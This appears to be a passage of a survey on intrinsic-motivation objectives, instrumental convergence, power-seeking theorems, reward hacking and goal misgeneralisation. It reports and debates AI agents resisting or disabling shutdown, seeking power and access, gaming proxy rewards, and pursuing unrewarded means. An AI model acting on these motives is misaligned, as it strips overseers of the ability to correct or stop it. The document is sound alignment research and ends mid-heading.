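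In a predator-and-prey game, a simulated mouse had to leave a safe home to reach food while a cat chased it. The MOP mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and then slipped away to the food. It ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while the survival agent ran clockwise up to 90% of the time. The MOP mouse fled when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when it was close to starving.

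The same contrast appeared with a pole hinged to a moving cart. An agent died if the cart reached the end of its track or the pole tipped more than 36 degrees. The survival agent kept the pole nearly upright, as far from danger as possible. The MOP agent swung it from side to side across the permitted range, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. The MOP agent's behavior was still more varied when the researchers added enough randomness to the survival agent's actions that both agents lived equally long.

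Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot, using a neural network to estimate values because there were too many states to calculate them exactly. With no reward for walking, the MOP robot learned to balance, walk, jump and spin. The survival robot often stayed where it was. When the researchers added a food source and a limited store of energy, the MOP robot went straight to the food, then began to wander.

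In one experiment, a pet wandered at random in a small arena, and the agent could open or close a fence across the middle by pressing a lever in one corner. The fence blocked the pet but not the agent. With α = 1 and β = 0, the agent was rewarded only for the entropy of its own choices, including whether to press the lever, and the fence was open about half the time. With β = 1, the agent was also rewarded for the entropy of the pet's movements, and it kept the fence open nearly all the time.

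Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some variety in its own actions and the pet gains freedom. But the formula rewards the pet's unpredictability, not its wellbeing. If the pet always walked straight to its bowl when the fence was open, and the agent knew this, the pet's movements would add no entropy and the agent would have no reason to let it through.

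### The noisy room

An agent rewarded for state entropy may also seek out randomness that it cannot control. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy. Whatever the agent did there, it moved at random to a neighbouring cell or stayed where it was, so its one-step empowerment was zero. But with α = 1 and β = 0.3, a step in the middle of that room, where nine results were equally likely, can earn ln 9 + 0.3 ln 9 = 2.86 nats, compared with 2.20 in an ordinary room.

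The agent spent more time in the noisy room as β increased. Raising γ, which gives the distant future more weight, had the opposite effect, because the agent could not reliably reach food from that room and starvation would end all future variety. In a version of the cart-and-pole test where the motor sometimes failed on the right half of the track, agents also spent more time on the noisy side as β increased, which shortened their lives considerably in some settings.

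Foresight helps in these cases because the noise endangers the agent's later options. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which foresight doesn't help, because the MOP rewards unpredictable results regardless of how much the agent learns from them. The agent doesn't know which of two possible worlds it is in. It can choose READ, an informative action whose result is certain in each world, or NOISE, which has two equally likely results. With both entropy weights set to 1, NOISE earns an extra ln 2 nats, so the optimal policy chooses it exp(ln 2) = 2 times as often as READ. The agent therefore chooses READ only a third of the time, for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

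### Empowerment, active inference and the MOP

Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023) reported in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* that agents maximising empowerment settled into a small set of states and actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the same pattern in more detail. In the four rooms, an agent maximising five-step empowerment moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. With the cart and pole, it kept the pole close to upright.

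The MOP becomes more like empowerment if β is negative. The agent is then rewarded for entropy in its actions and penalized when their results are unpredictable, which is roughly a preference for many controllable options. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention this approximation but do not test it.

They also compared the MOP with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has built-in expectations about the states it should be in, such as being well fed. The agent acts to make these expectations come true and to reduce its uncertainty about the world. They proved that, in the version they tested, an optimal agent always takes the same action in a given state at a given time, unless several actions tie for best. In the four rooms, even a slight preference for the food's location kept the agent there.

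Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, replies that fuller versions of active inference also maximise the entropy of the agent's policy, so the agent need not be so predictable. He sees all three theories as ways of maximising entropy under a constraint. Under empowerment, the agent seeks varied results that it can control, while under active inference it seeks variety within the states it expects. Kiefer argues that the MOP also has a constraint, hidden in how it represents death.

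In the MOP experiments, death is a state of zero entropy because the agent has no actions left. But a physical body decays after death and mixes with its surroundings, which increases entropy. Kiefer concludes that death "ought to be attractive" to a MOP agent unless its model already separates the agent from the rest of the world. With β = 0, the agent is rewarded only for the entropy of its own actions, so it does not count the entropy of decay. But Kiefer considers this division between the agent's actions and everything else to be the hidden constraint. With β > 0, how the agent values death could depend on whether the designer's list of states includes what happens to the body afterwards.

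Kiefer also notes that the MOP experiments let agents see everything relevant about their world. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the theory to agents with incomplete information by adding the agent's beliefs to its state. The test world was a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and the agent could check a source only by going to it. Between visits, it tracked the probability that each source had food. Again, the designers gave the agent no task.

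The MOP agent, with β = 0, travelled between the two food sources when it had plenty of energy, and headed more directly for food when its energy fell to about half. The active inference agent had a setting, d, that controlled how strongly it favoured the actions it rated best. At d = 0.8 it lived about as long as the MOP agent and its choices were about as variable, but it made only 3.8 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the MOP agent. It spent 41% of its time on a food source, while the MOP agent spent 26%.

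At d = 10, the active inference agent spent 99.8% of its time at a single source and survived an average of 4,883 steps, compared with 539 at d = 0.5. The MOP agent lived about as long as the active inference agent at d = 0.8, so it gave up much of the lifespan it could have had by staying beside one source. A MOP agent avoids death because death ends its variety, but it will accept a shorter life to get more variety.

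The empowerment agent also stayed near one source. It looked only five steps ahead, and the sources were eight steps apart, so its short horizon may explain this just as well as its objective does. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found that a longer horizon required too much computation.

Their results for active inference depend partly on the penalty for dying. They set it at 100, although the agent's stated preferences implied about 1,382. At the higher penalty, the agent lived much longer and explored less. With no penalty and d below about 2.5, it rated being close to starvation above being well fed.

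## Options sought as a means and options sought as an end

A robot that cares only about delivering parcels may still keep its options open, for example by charging its battery, because it can't deliver anything with a flat one. It values the charged battery as a means. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open, because these help with so many goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for this informally in 2008, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012.

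### Averaging over possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned a version of the claim into theorems. They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each possible goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state, and the POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the optimal value of s under R, and E averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, so the score doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

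Suppose the parcel robot is at a junction where it can either press its own off switch or enter a hallway that leads to the mail room and the library. Once it picks a room, it stays there for good. Suppose each of the three possible end states has a reward that is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Once the robot is off, it has no choices left, so its average reward is 1/2. From the hallway, it can pick the room with the higher reward, and the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3. So the off state has a POWER of 1/2 and the hallway has a POWER of 2/3, for any discount factor.

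POWER can differ between states that have equal empowerment. Suppose a robot enters a building, picks one of two ground-floor rooms, and then goes up to one of two upper rooms. In one building, each ground-floor room has stairs only to its own upper room. In another, each has stairs to both. The robot can reach two places at each step in either building, so its one-step and two-step empowerment are 1 bit in both. Its POWER is higher in the second building because it can visit the room it prefers on each floor. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to argue that POWER better captures control over the whole future.

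### What the theorems prove

The first theorem compares two states by the futures available from them. One state's futures contain a copy of another's if relabelling some states turns every future in the smaller set into one in the larger. The state with the larger set then has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. For the robot, swapping the labels "off" and "mail room" turns staying off forever into staying in the mail room forever, which is possible from the hallway.

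"Most" here means that if any reward function's numbers are reshuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

A similar theorem covers actions. If the futures that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, the first action tends to be optimal, provided the agent has no other route to the states involved. Suppose the robot cares only about where it ends up, and the three end states are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Pressing the off switch is best in two of the six possible orders and entering the hallway is best in the other four, because swapping the switch's value with that of either room turns each order that favours the switch into one that favours the hallway.

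Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues prove a further result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only the final state or cycle of states affects that average. If such an agent can reach several absorbing states, it will tend not to end up in any particular one. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings within reach, so survival is optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

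The theorems don't show that optimal agents maximize POWER. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone with a device that can teleport them anywhere on Earth except one spot, who could take an extra step to upgrade it to reach that spot too. The upgrade increases their POWER, but for most destinations it is better to leave at once. Turner and colleagues also work through a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

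### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents rarely find the best policy, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure has settings, such as its reward function. Suppose each setting that makes it choose an outcome from set A can be rearranged into n different settings that make it choose from set B, and no two of the original settings produce the same rearrangement. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A, and n is 2 for the robot at the junction.

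A procedure that picks an end state at random trivially meets the condition, and so does one that tries out actions and then repeats whichever produced the most reward. The condition excludes a procedure that always presses the off switch, whatever its settings.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the game's first room, so changing the reward can't make it go anywhere else. A better explorer will fetch either a key from the first room or a sword from a later one, depending on which is worth more, so making the sword worth more than the key gets it to leave. They expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power, though they call part of this reasoning speculation. The argument also applies only to agents that choose between outcomes. On AXRP,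 Turner said that without further assumptions, there is no such convergence on seeking power for an agent that grades its actions directly, for example by how much it predicts a person would approve of them.

### From most goals to an actual agent

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these theorems don't come close to showing that AI agents will disempower humanity. Even if power would help with most goals, agents may not pursue it, because doing so can conflict with their other goals. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that does pursue power may also want far less than it would need to disempower humanity.

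Thorstad adds that this stage of the argument needs to show why an agent would try to disempower people, and that proving agents avoid shutdown would only explain why people might fail to stop one that was already trying. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes it from others. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

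Another objection concerns how the theorems count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave. There it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its futures contain copies of those outside, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Designers could then remove the threat by building a Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the same doubt applies to the argument about shutdown. A defender could reasonably reply that only differences that goals are likely to be about should count as separate states, but this adds an assumption about goals that the theorems were supposed to do without.

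Thorstad also questions what the reshuffled reward functions have to do with any actual agent. If a robot values being off at 10, the mail room at 5 and the library at 0, it will press the switch, even though four of the six ways to assign those values favour the hallway. The count matters only if training could easily have produced one of the other assignments. Thorstad thinks this unlikely for an agent that can learn morality from reasonably good data, just as he could not easily have grown up to prefer robbing an old lady to helping her cross the street. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a partial reply by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who in 2023 considered only goals compatible with an agent's training. They gave a formal argument, rather than experimental evidence, that an agent that learned one of these goals would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

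### When options have no ranking

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence claim without using reward functions over states. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because the agent can always ignore it.

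Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for these choices, we can't rank every pair of positions by power in a way that predicts which one an agent is more likely to choose, unless we know more about its goals. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

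An agent that finds nine of the ten outcomes perfect (worth 1) and one worthless (worth 0) prefers to rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that finds only one outcome perfect and the rest worthless prefers to boost that one, which gives it an expected value of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which position gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes it values.

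Tarsney replies that an agent able to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would be in a position preferable under nearly every goal, so the gaps in the ranking would matter less. But he thinks convergence may predict little where even the strongest agents can hope for only limited power and pursuing it is risky. He also suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike power-seeking in itself than to like it, so the overall tendency could survive. But designers do know something about the agents they train, and may be able to make the dislike more likely.

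Clark argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, anyone who can stop the agent lowers its expected success, so the agent has some reason to reduce the chance that they will. This argument avoids counting goals and the problem of ranking positions. It assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect the people who stop it to be correcting a mistake. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may prefer to defer to them. Clark also concedes that his argument gives only the direction of the incentive, while Thorstad's objection was largely about its size.

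### Spending options and keeping them

In all of these arguments, agents use their options to achieve something else. An agent with a goal gives up options when doing so serves that goal. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, which ends the run, and nothing for wandering around with it. The robot delivers the parcel and gives up the chance to take it anywhere else.

An agent that values options for their own sake doesn't keep them for any further purpose. Suppose the robot can do nothing more after the delivery, but could still choose between two rooms while in the hallway. The delivered state has an empowerment of 0 bits and the hallway has 1 bit, so a robot that maximises empowerment keeps the parcel. Raising the reward for delivery from 1 to 1,000 would not change its choice, because the reward isn't part of its objective.

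An agent that values options for their own sake avoids shutdown because of its objective, so predicting this behaviour doesn't require a theorem about what most goals favour. Empowerment and the maximum occupancy principle both give death a score of zero, the lowest possible. An agent built to maximise POWER itself also has an incentive to avoid shutdown. If the rewards of different states are independent draws from the same distribution, the POWER of an absorbing state, such as shutdown, is the average reward, which is the lowest POWER any state can have.

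Thorstad's point about reshuffled reward functions therefore doesn't apply to these agents, because their own objective ranks the off state lowest. His point about degree still applies, because a low score for being off doesn't show that an agent would harm people to stay on. However, an option-based objective contains no concern for people that would hold the agent back. Dreamland might even work on such an agent, since a large closed network of distinguishable states could offer more options than the world outside, but the agent would then be no use for deliveries.

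The agent's tendency to avoid shutdown depends on how it models shutdown. If it expects someone to switch it back on soon, being off is not an absorbing state, and it may lose few options. If shutdown lies beyond its horizon, the objective gives it no reason to act yet.

### Cheap options, deadlines and finished tasks

The two kinds of agent can be hard to tell apart when keeping options open requires little sacrifice. A robot that might need a door for a delivery will leave it unlocked if doing so has no downside, and so will a robot that values options as such. A goal-directed robot will even give something up to gain options. Tarsney shows that if a position improves an agent's lotteries in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. But a goal-directed robot makes such sacrifices only for what the extra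 options could contribute to its goal. If it knows that no delivery will ever require the door, it has no reason to take a minute to unlock it, whereas a robot that values options as such might delay a delivery to do so.

A robot that seeks options as a means can behave differently near a deadline from one that seeks them as an end. Suppose a timer will cut the robot's power at five o'clock, and only deliveries before five earn a reward. Spare routes become less useful to the goal-directed robot as five approaches, and it has no reason to stop the timer. For a robot that maximises ten-step empowerment, five steps before the cut, the result depends on whether it can stop the timer. If it can't, every ten-step plan ends in the same powerless state, so every position scores zero and the robot has no preference between them. If it can reach the timer and stop it, plans that do so lead to different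 places, and the positions that allow this score highest. A designer could remove this incentive by counting options only up to five o'clock instead of always looking ten steps ahead.

Instrumental convergence can also weaken when every run ends in the same way. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Turner about a version of Pac-Man in which every game ends on the same screen. Turner agreed that agents that care only about average reward over an unlimited future would not necessarily tend to stay alive in that game, because they reach the same final state whatever they do. Filan found this an odd prediction about intelligent agents. Turner suggested considering instead agents that discount the future slightly, because they still care about what happens before the final screen.

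What a goal-directed robot does after delivering its last parcel depends on what it is rewarded for. If it is rewarded once, at the moment of delivery, shutting down afterwards doesn't reduce its reward. If it receives a reward of 1 for every step that the parcel stays on the desk, it may have reason to keep running and guard the parcel. An option-based agent never reaches a point where its work is done. A delivery matters to the agent only if it adds or removes options, and being switched off afterwards is as bad for its objective as being switched off before.

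### Both motives in one idealised agent

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideal reward-maximising agent would seek power both as a means and as an end. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each in light of its experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible plans.

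Hayashi and Takahashi give Self-AIXI an objective with an extra term for how far its policy is from the best one, and show that this term also appears in a formula for variational empowerment:

variational empowerment = I(actions; future) − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ)

I is the mutual information between the agent's actions and what follows. D measures the gap between the optimal policy π* and the agent's own policy ζ, and is never negative. Earlier work proved that, under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches the best possible. Hayashi and Takahashi infer from this that D shrinks to zero. They conclude that the agent ends up maximising empowerment, so it seeks power partly from an intrinsic drive and not only to gain reward.

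The limit shows only that variational empowerment becomes equal to I when the gap closes, not that I becomes large. For example, if the best policy in some environment is to deliver a parcel and then shut down for good, an agent that learned this policy perfectly would have no gap left and would finish with no options. Hayashi and Takahashi also say that maximising reward often requires states with a lot of control, but that is instrumental convergence again.

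They illustrate the intrinsic motive with a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward. The first region is partly unknown, and it offers more actions and more to learn than the second. They write that an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the first region. A far-sighted reward maximiser could also prefer it, because the unknown part might contain larger rewards. Their analysis includes no experiments, and it assumes that the agent starts with some belief in the true environment, has unlimited computing power and memory, and can estimate its own empowerment.

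### What an agent's behaviour reveals

Observing that an agent has gained access or resources isn't enough to tell why it wanted them. Song and colleagues recorded a jump in effective empowerment when GPT-4o logged in to a shop's administration site, but the jump would have been much the same whether the agent was trying to complete a task, satisfy curiosity or have more pages within reach. An agent may also come to value access for its own sake because its designers rewarded logging in as a step towards the task, which is an example of conflation.

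Tests are more informative when pursuing the goal and keeping options open lead to different choices. A tester could offer the agent access that cannot help with its task, or let it complete the task in a way that ends the run. An agent that only wants to finish the task should ignore the useless access and accept the ending. But a goal-directed agent that expects more tasks later has reason to keep a password it doesn't need yet, and an agent whose goal differs from the one the tester assumes may have a use for access that looks useless.

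The motive affects how designers can correct the behaviour. If an agent collects passwords because they help with its task, designers can change the task or give the agent another way to do it. If the agent values access for its own sake, neither change removes the motive, so designers have to change the objective or offset it, for example with a penalty for gaining power.

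## How rewarding the means leads away from the goal

A robot must pick up a parcel before delivering it, so a designer who wants deliveries might also reward the robot for pickups. The extra reward makes the task easier to learn, but it also lets the robot score well without delivering anything. Researchers have worked out when a proxy objective can fail in this way, and how small a reward for the means can cause the failure.

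### When improving the proxy can do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions by how they rank policies. Let J₁(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π under the true reward, which expresses the intended goal, and J₂(π) the same total under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

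J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no switch between policies does this, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable as a pair, and an agent that improves its proxy score can never do worse by the intended goal.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. If it can, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks a 50% chance of cleaning the attic, worth 0.5 on both measures, above cleaning the kitchen, which is worth 0 on the proxy but 1 to the owner.

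Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can choose any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks them all as equal. The result still holds if the agent can choose only policies that score close to the best, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

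The proof relies on a policy's return being a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are these discounted visit counts, policies with equal return lie on a flat surface. Unless the surfaces for the two rewards are parallel, some small change in policy raises one return and lowers the other.

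With a finite list of policies, there are gaps between the points, and a useful unhackable proxy always exists provided that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition, slightly correcting the original result.

Hackability is a strict standard. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though Skalse and colleagues point out that the robot is very unlikely to find that policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if maximising it earns less true reward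 than the reference policy does. Because this definition already requires a correlation, the correlation of 0.41 that Matusch and colleagues found between empowerment and task reward is little protection.

### Which option-based objectives the result covers

For a given horizon and set of sensors, empowerment gives each state one number that doesn't depend on what the agent does next. POWER, which averages a state's optimal value over many possible goals, does the same. A designer can use either score as a reward function, and the theorem then applies. Some change of policy will give the agent more options but less task reward, unless the score ranks policies in the same order as the task does or ranks them all equally.

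The theorem doesn't cover path entropy, because the reward for an action depends on how likely the policy was to choose it, so the return isn't a fixed set of rewards weighted by visit counts. A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion for the maximum occupancy principle (MOP). The best MOP policy gives every available action some probability. If one of those actions is a mistake for the task, the best policy for the task never takes it. Each policy therefore scores higher than the other on its own objective, so the MOP and the task reward rank the two in opposite order.

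An agent that computes its options from a learned model of the world can also be misled by errors in that model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that even with the right reward, a wrong model will rank some pair of stochastic policies in the opposite order from their true ranking, unless it ranks all policies correctly or one of the two rankings is a complete tie. The possible harm grows as the agent gives more weight to future rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and, at each step, the model assigns at most 0.1% of the probability to the wrong outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a simple bound limits the loss from such a reversal to 0.1, out of a possible total reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 10 out of 100.

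### A reward for holding the parcel

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study proxies that pay for usefulness. Their main example has three states, which the parcel robot can illustrate:

- In the *common state*, the robot waits for a parcel and earns 0. If it is willing to move on, it gets a parcel with a small probability ε at each step.
- In the *instrumental goal*, it holds a parcel, which costs it 1 per step. It can keep holding the parcel or deliver it.
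- In the *terminal goal*, it delivers the parcel and earns M. Whatever it does next, it goes back to waiting.

The designers want the highest average reward per step. Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/100. A robot that always moves on spends, on average, 100 of every 102 steps waiting, one holding a parcel and one delivering it. Its average reward is (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19. The worst a robot can do is pick up a parcel and hold it forever, which averages −1 per step.

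Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each step spent holding a parcel, and otherwise matches the true reward. Holding a parcel forever scores 1 per step, while delivering parcels scores (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore never delivers anything, and its average true reward is −1 per step.

A much smaller payment would have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues show that the robot will hold the parcel forever if the proxy r̂ meets two conditions:

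r̂(hold) > r̂(wait)

r̂(hold) > [r̂(wait) + ε r̂(deliver)] / (1 + ε)

Here the second condition requires a payment of more than 0.198, which is less than a hundredth of the reward for delivery.

### Conflation

Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error *conflation*, which means giving a state reward because it is useful for reaching something else. To define it, they use a version of the value function suited to average reward:

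V*(s) = lim E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ) − r*)], as γ approaches 1

Here r* is the best possible average reward, and the agent follows the best policy from state s. V* therefore measures how much better it is to start from s than to collect the average reward all along. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive number c, some number k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't change the policies it favours. The degree of conflation, β, is the weight on value, so at β = 1 the proxy treats value as if it were reward.

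The figures below are for the parcel robot with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, with V* shifted so that waiting has value 0.

| State | True reward r | Value V* | Proxy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding a parcel | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Delivering it | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

Holding a parcel carries a penalty, but it is almost as valuable as delivering one because delivery is only a step away. Even a weight of β = 0.1 on value turns the penalty for holding into a reward of nearly 1. The robot stops delivering once β exceeds about 0.06. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.001.

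Their first theorem generalises this pattern. For any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1.

They also explain the result geometrically. Under each policy, the robot spends some long-run share of its time in each of the three states, and these shares define a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. The points the robot can reach form a smaller triangle inside it, whose corners represent waiting forever, holding forever and following the intended policy. Because parcels are rare, the robot spends only 1/102 of its time on delivery even under the intended policy, so the smaller triangle is very flat.

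A reward function is a direction in this picture, and maximising it selects the corner farthest in that direction. With a large M, the true reward points almost straight at the delivery corner, and maximising it selects the intended policy. But the small triangle is so flat that its upper edge, between the intended policy and holding forever, is almost at right angles to the true reward. Tilting the reward slightly towards the holding corner therefore makes that corner the farthest one.

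### How people's choices teach the mistake

Designers can introduce conflation themselves by adding rewards for progress, which is called shaping. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but others can change it. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 example in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in circles.

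Conflation can also arise when an agent learns its reward function from people's choices. Suppose an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. It can't tell from that choice alone why she made it. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

In a common method of reward learning, people compare short recordings of behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer the one with more reward in it. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider where each recording leaves off. They would then judge a recording by

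r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V*(s_T)

where s_T is its last state. Someone comparing a robot that picks up a parcel with one that ignores it will usually prefer the first, because a delivery can follow. The learning method attributes this preference to a reward for holding parcels.

The second theorem covers recordings that are one step long and start from the same state. If the comparisons link all the states and there is unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant, so the conflation is complete. Longer recordings produce a mixture of reward and value. The third theorem applies the one-step result to the three-state example. A robot that maximises the learned reward holds its parcel forever whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε = 1/100.

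How people express their preferences matters. Marklund and colleagues describe work by Bradley Knox and colleagues on learned rewards that score each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. An exact score preserves the best policy, since a robot that kept holding its parcel would lose points at every step. But in experiments, agents trained on approximate scores performed poorly.

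### Where small errors are dangerous

Marklund and colleagues think two properties of an environment make conflation dangerous: the agent can rarely visit states with high reward, and it can often visit some states that have high value but give much less reward than average. For example, deliveries are rare because parcels are rare, but the robot can hold a parcel indefinitely.

They find both properties in Atari games that Borja Ibarz and colleagues used to test learned rewards in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, and getting the key completes the level and ends the game. The agent received learned reward for reaching the top rung, so it stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him.

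A hypothetical AI therapist treats obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If it learns to value a minute's abstention for its own sake, it may keep asking for only a minute, because a cured patient leaves and earns it no more reward. Conflating means with goals could even lead an agent to avoid shutdown when its designers want it to shut down. If steps towards shutdown earn reward, the agent may keep taking them without ever shutting down.

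The three theorems don't establish how common these failures are. The result about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for most real reward functions. A learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, even if people's expectations influence it heavily.

### The agent that kept collecting keys

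An agent can also learn to pursue a means that nobody rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth fetching.

The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the screen displayed in a corner.

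Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. The reward function was correct, so this isn't a case of conflation in the reward. They suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because keys were a more frequent sign of progress than open chests. A spare key does give the agent an option, but the researchers inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour and note that other goals might explain their results.

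Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found the same problem in a similar maze game. They trained agents mostly on mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, then tested them on mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, agents put too much effort into keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were like the test mazes.

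They also tried selecting mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. When they calculated that score exactly, their most flexible method worked even when only one in 100,000 mazes in the original mix was of the second kind. When the method estimated the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than standard training. Agents rarely scored well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better they could do.

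Thorstad objects that examples like this one depend on very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o about hoarding keys, it rejected the strategy because the game gives points for opening chests. But a model that can explain the right strategy may not follow it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent on grids. When the agent needed a key to reach its goal, it succeeded every time. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and in 67.3% of runs in a version with two paths, one of which contained the key. This supports the idea that language models can pursue means that don't serve their goal, but picking up a spare key is far less serious than the catastrophic behaviour that Thorstad doubts.

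### From useful states to open options

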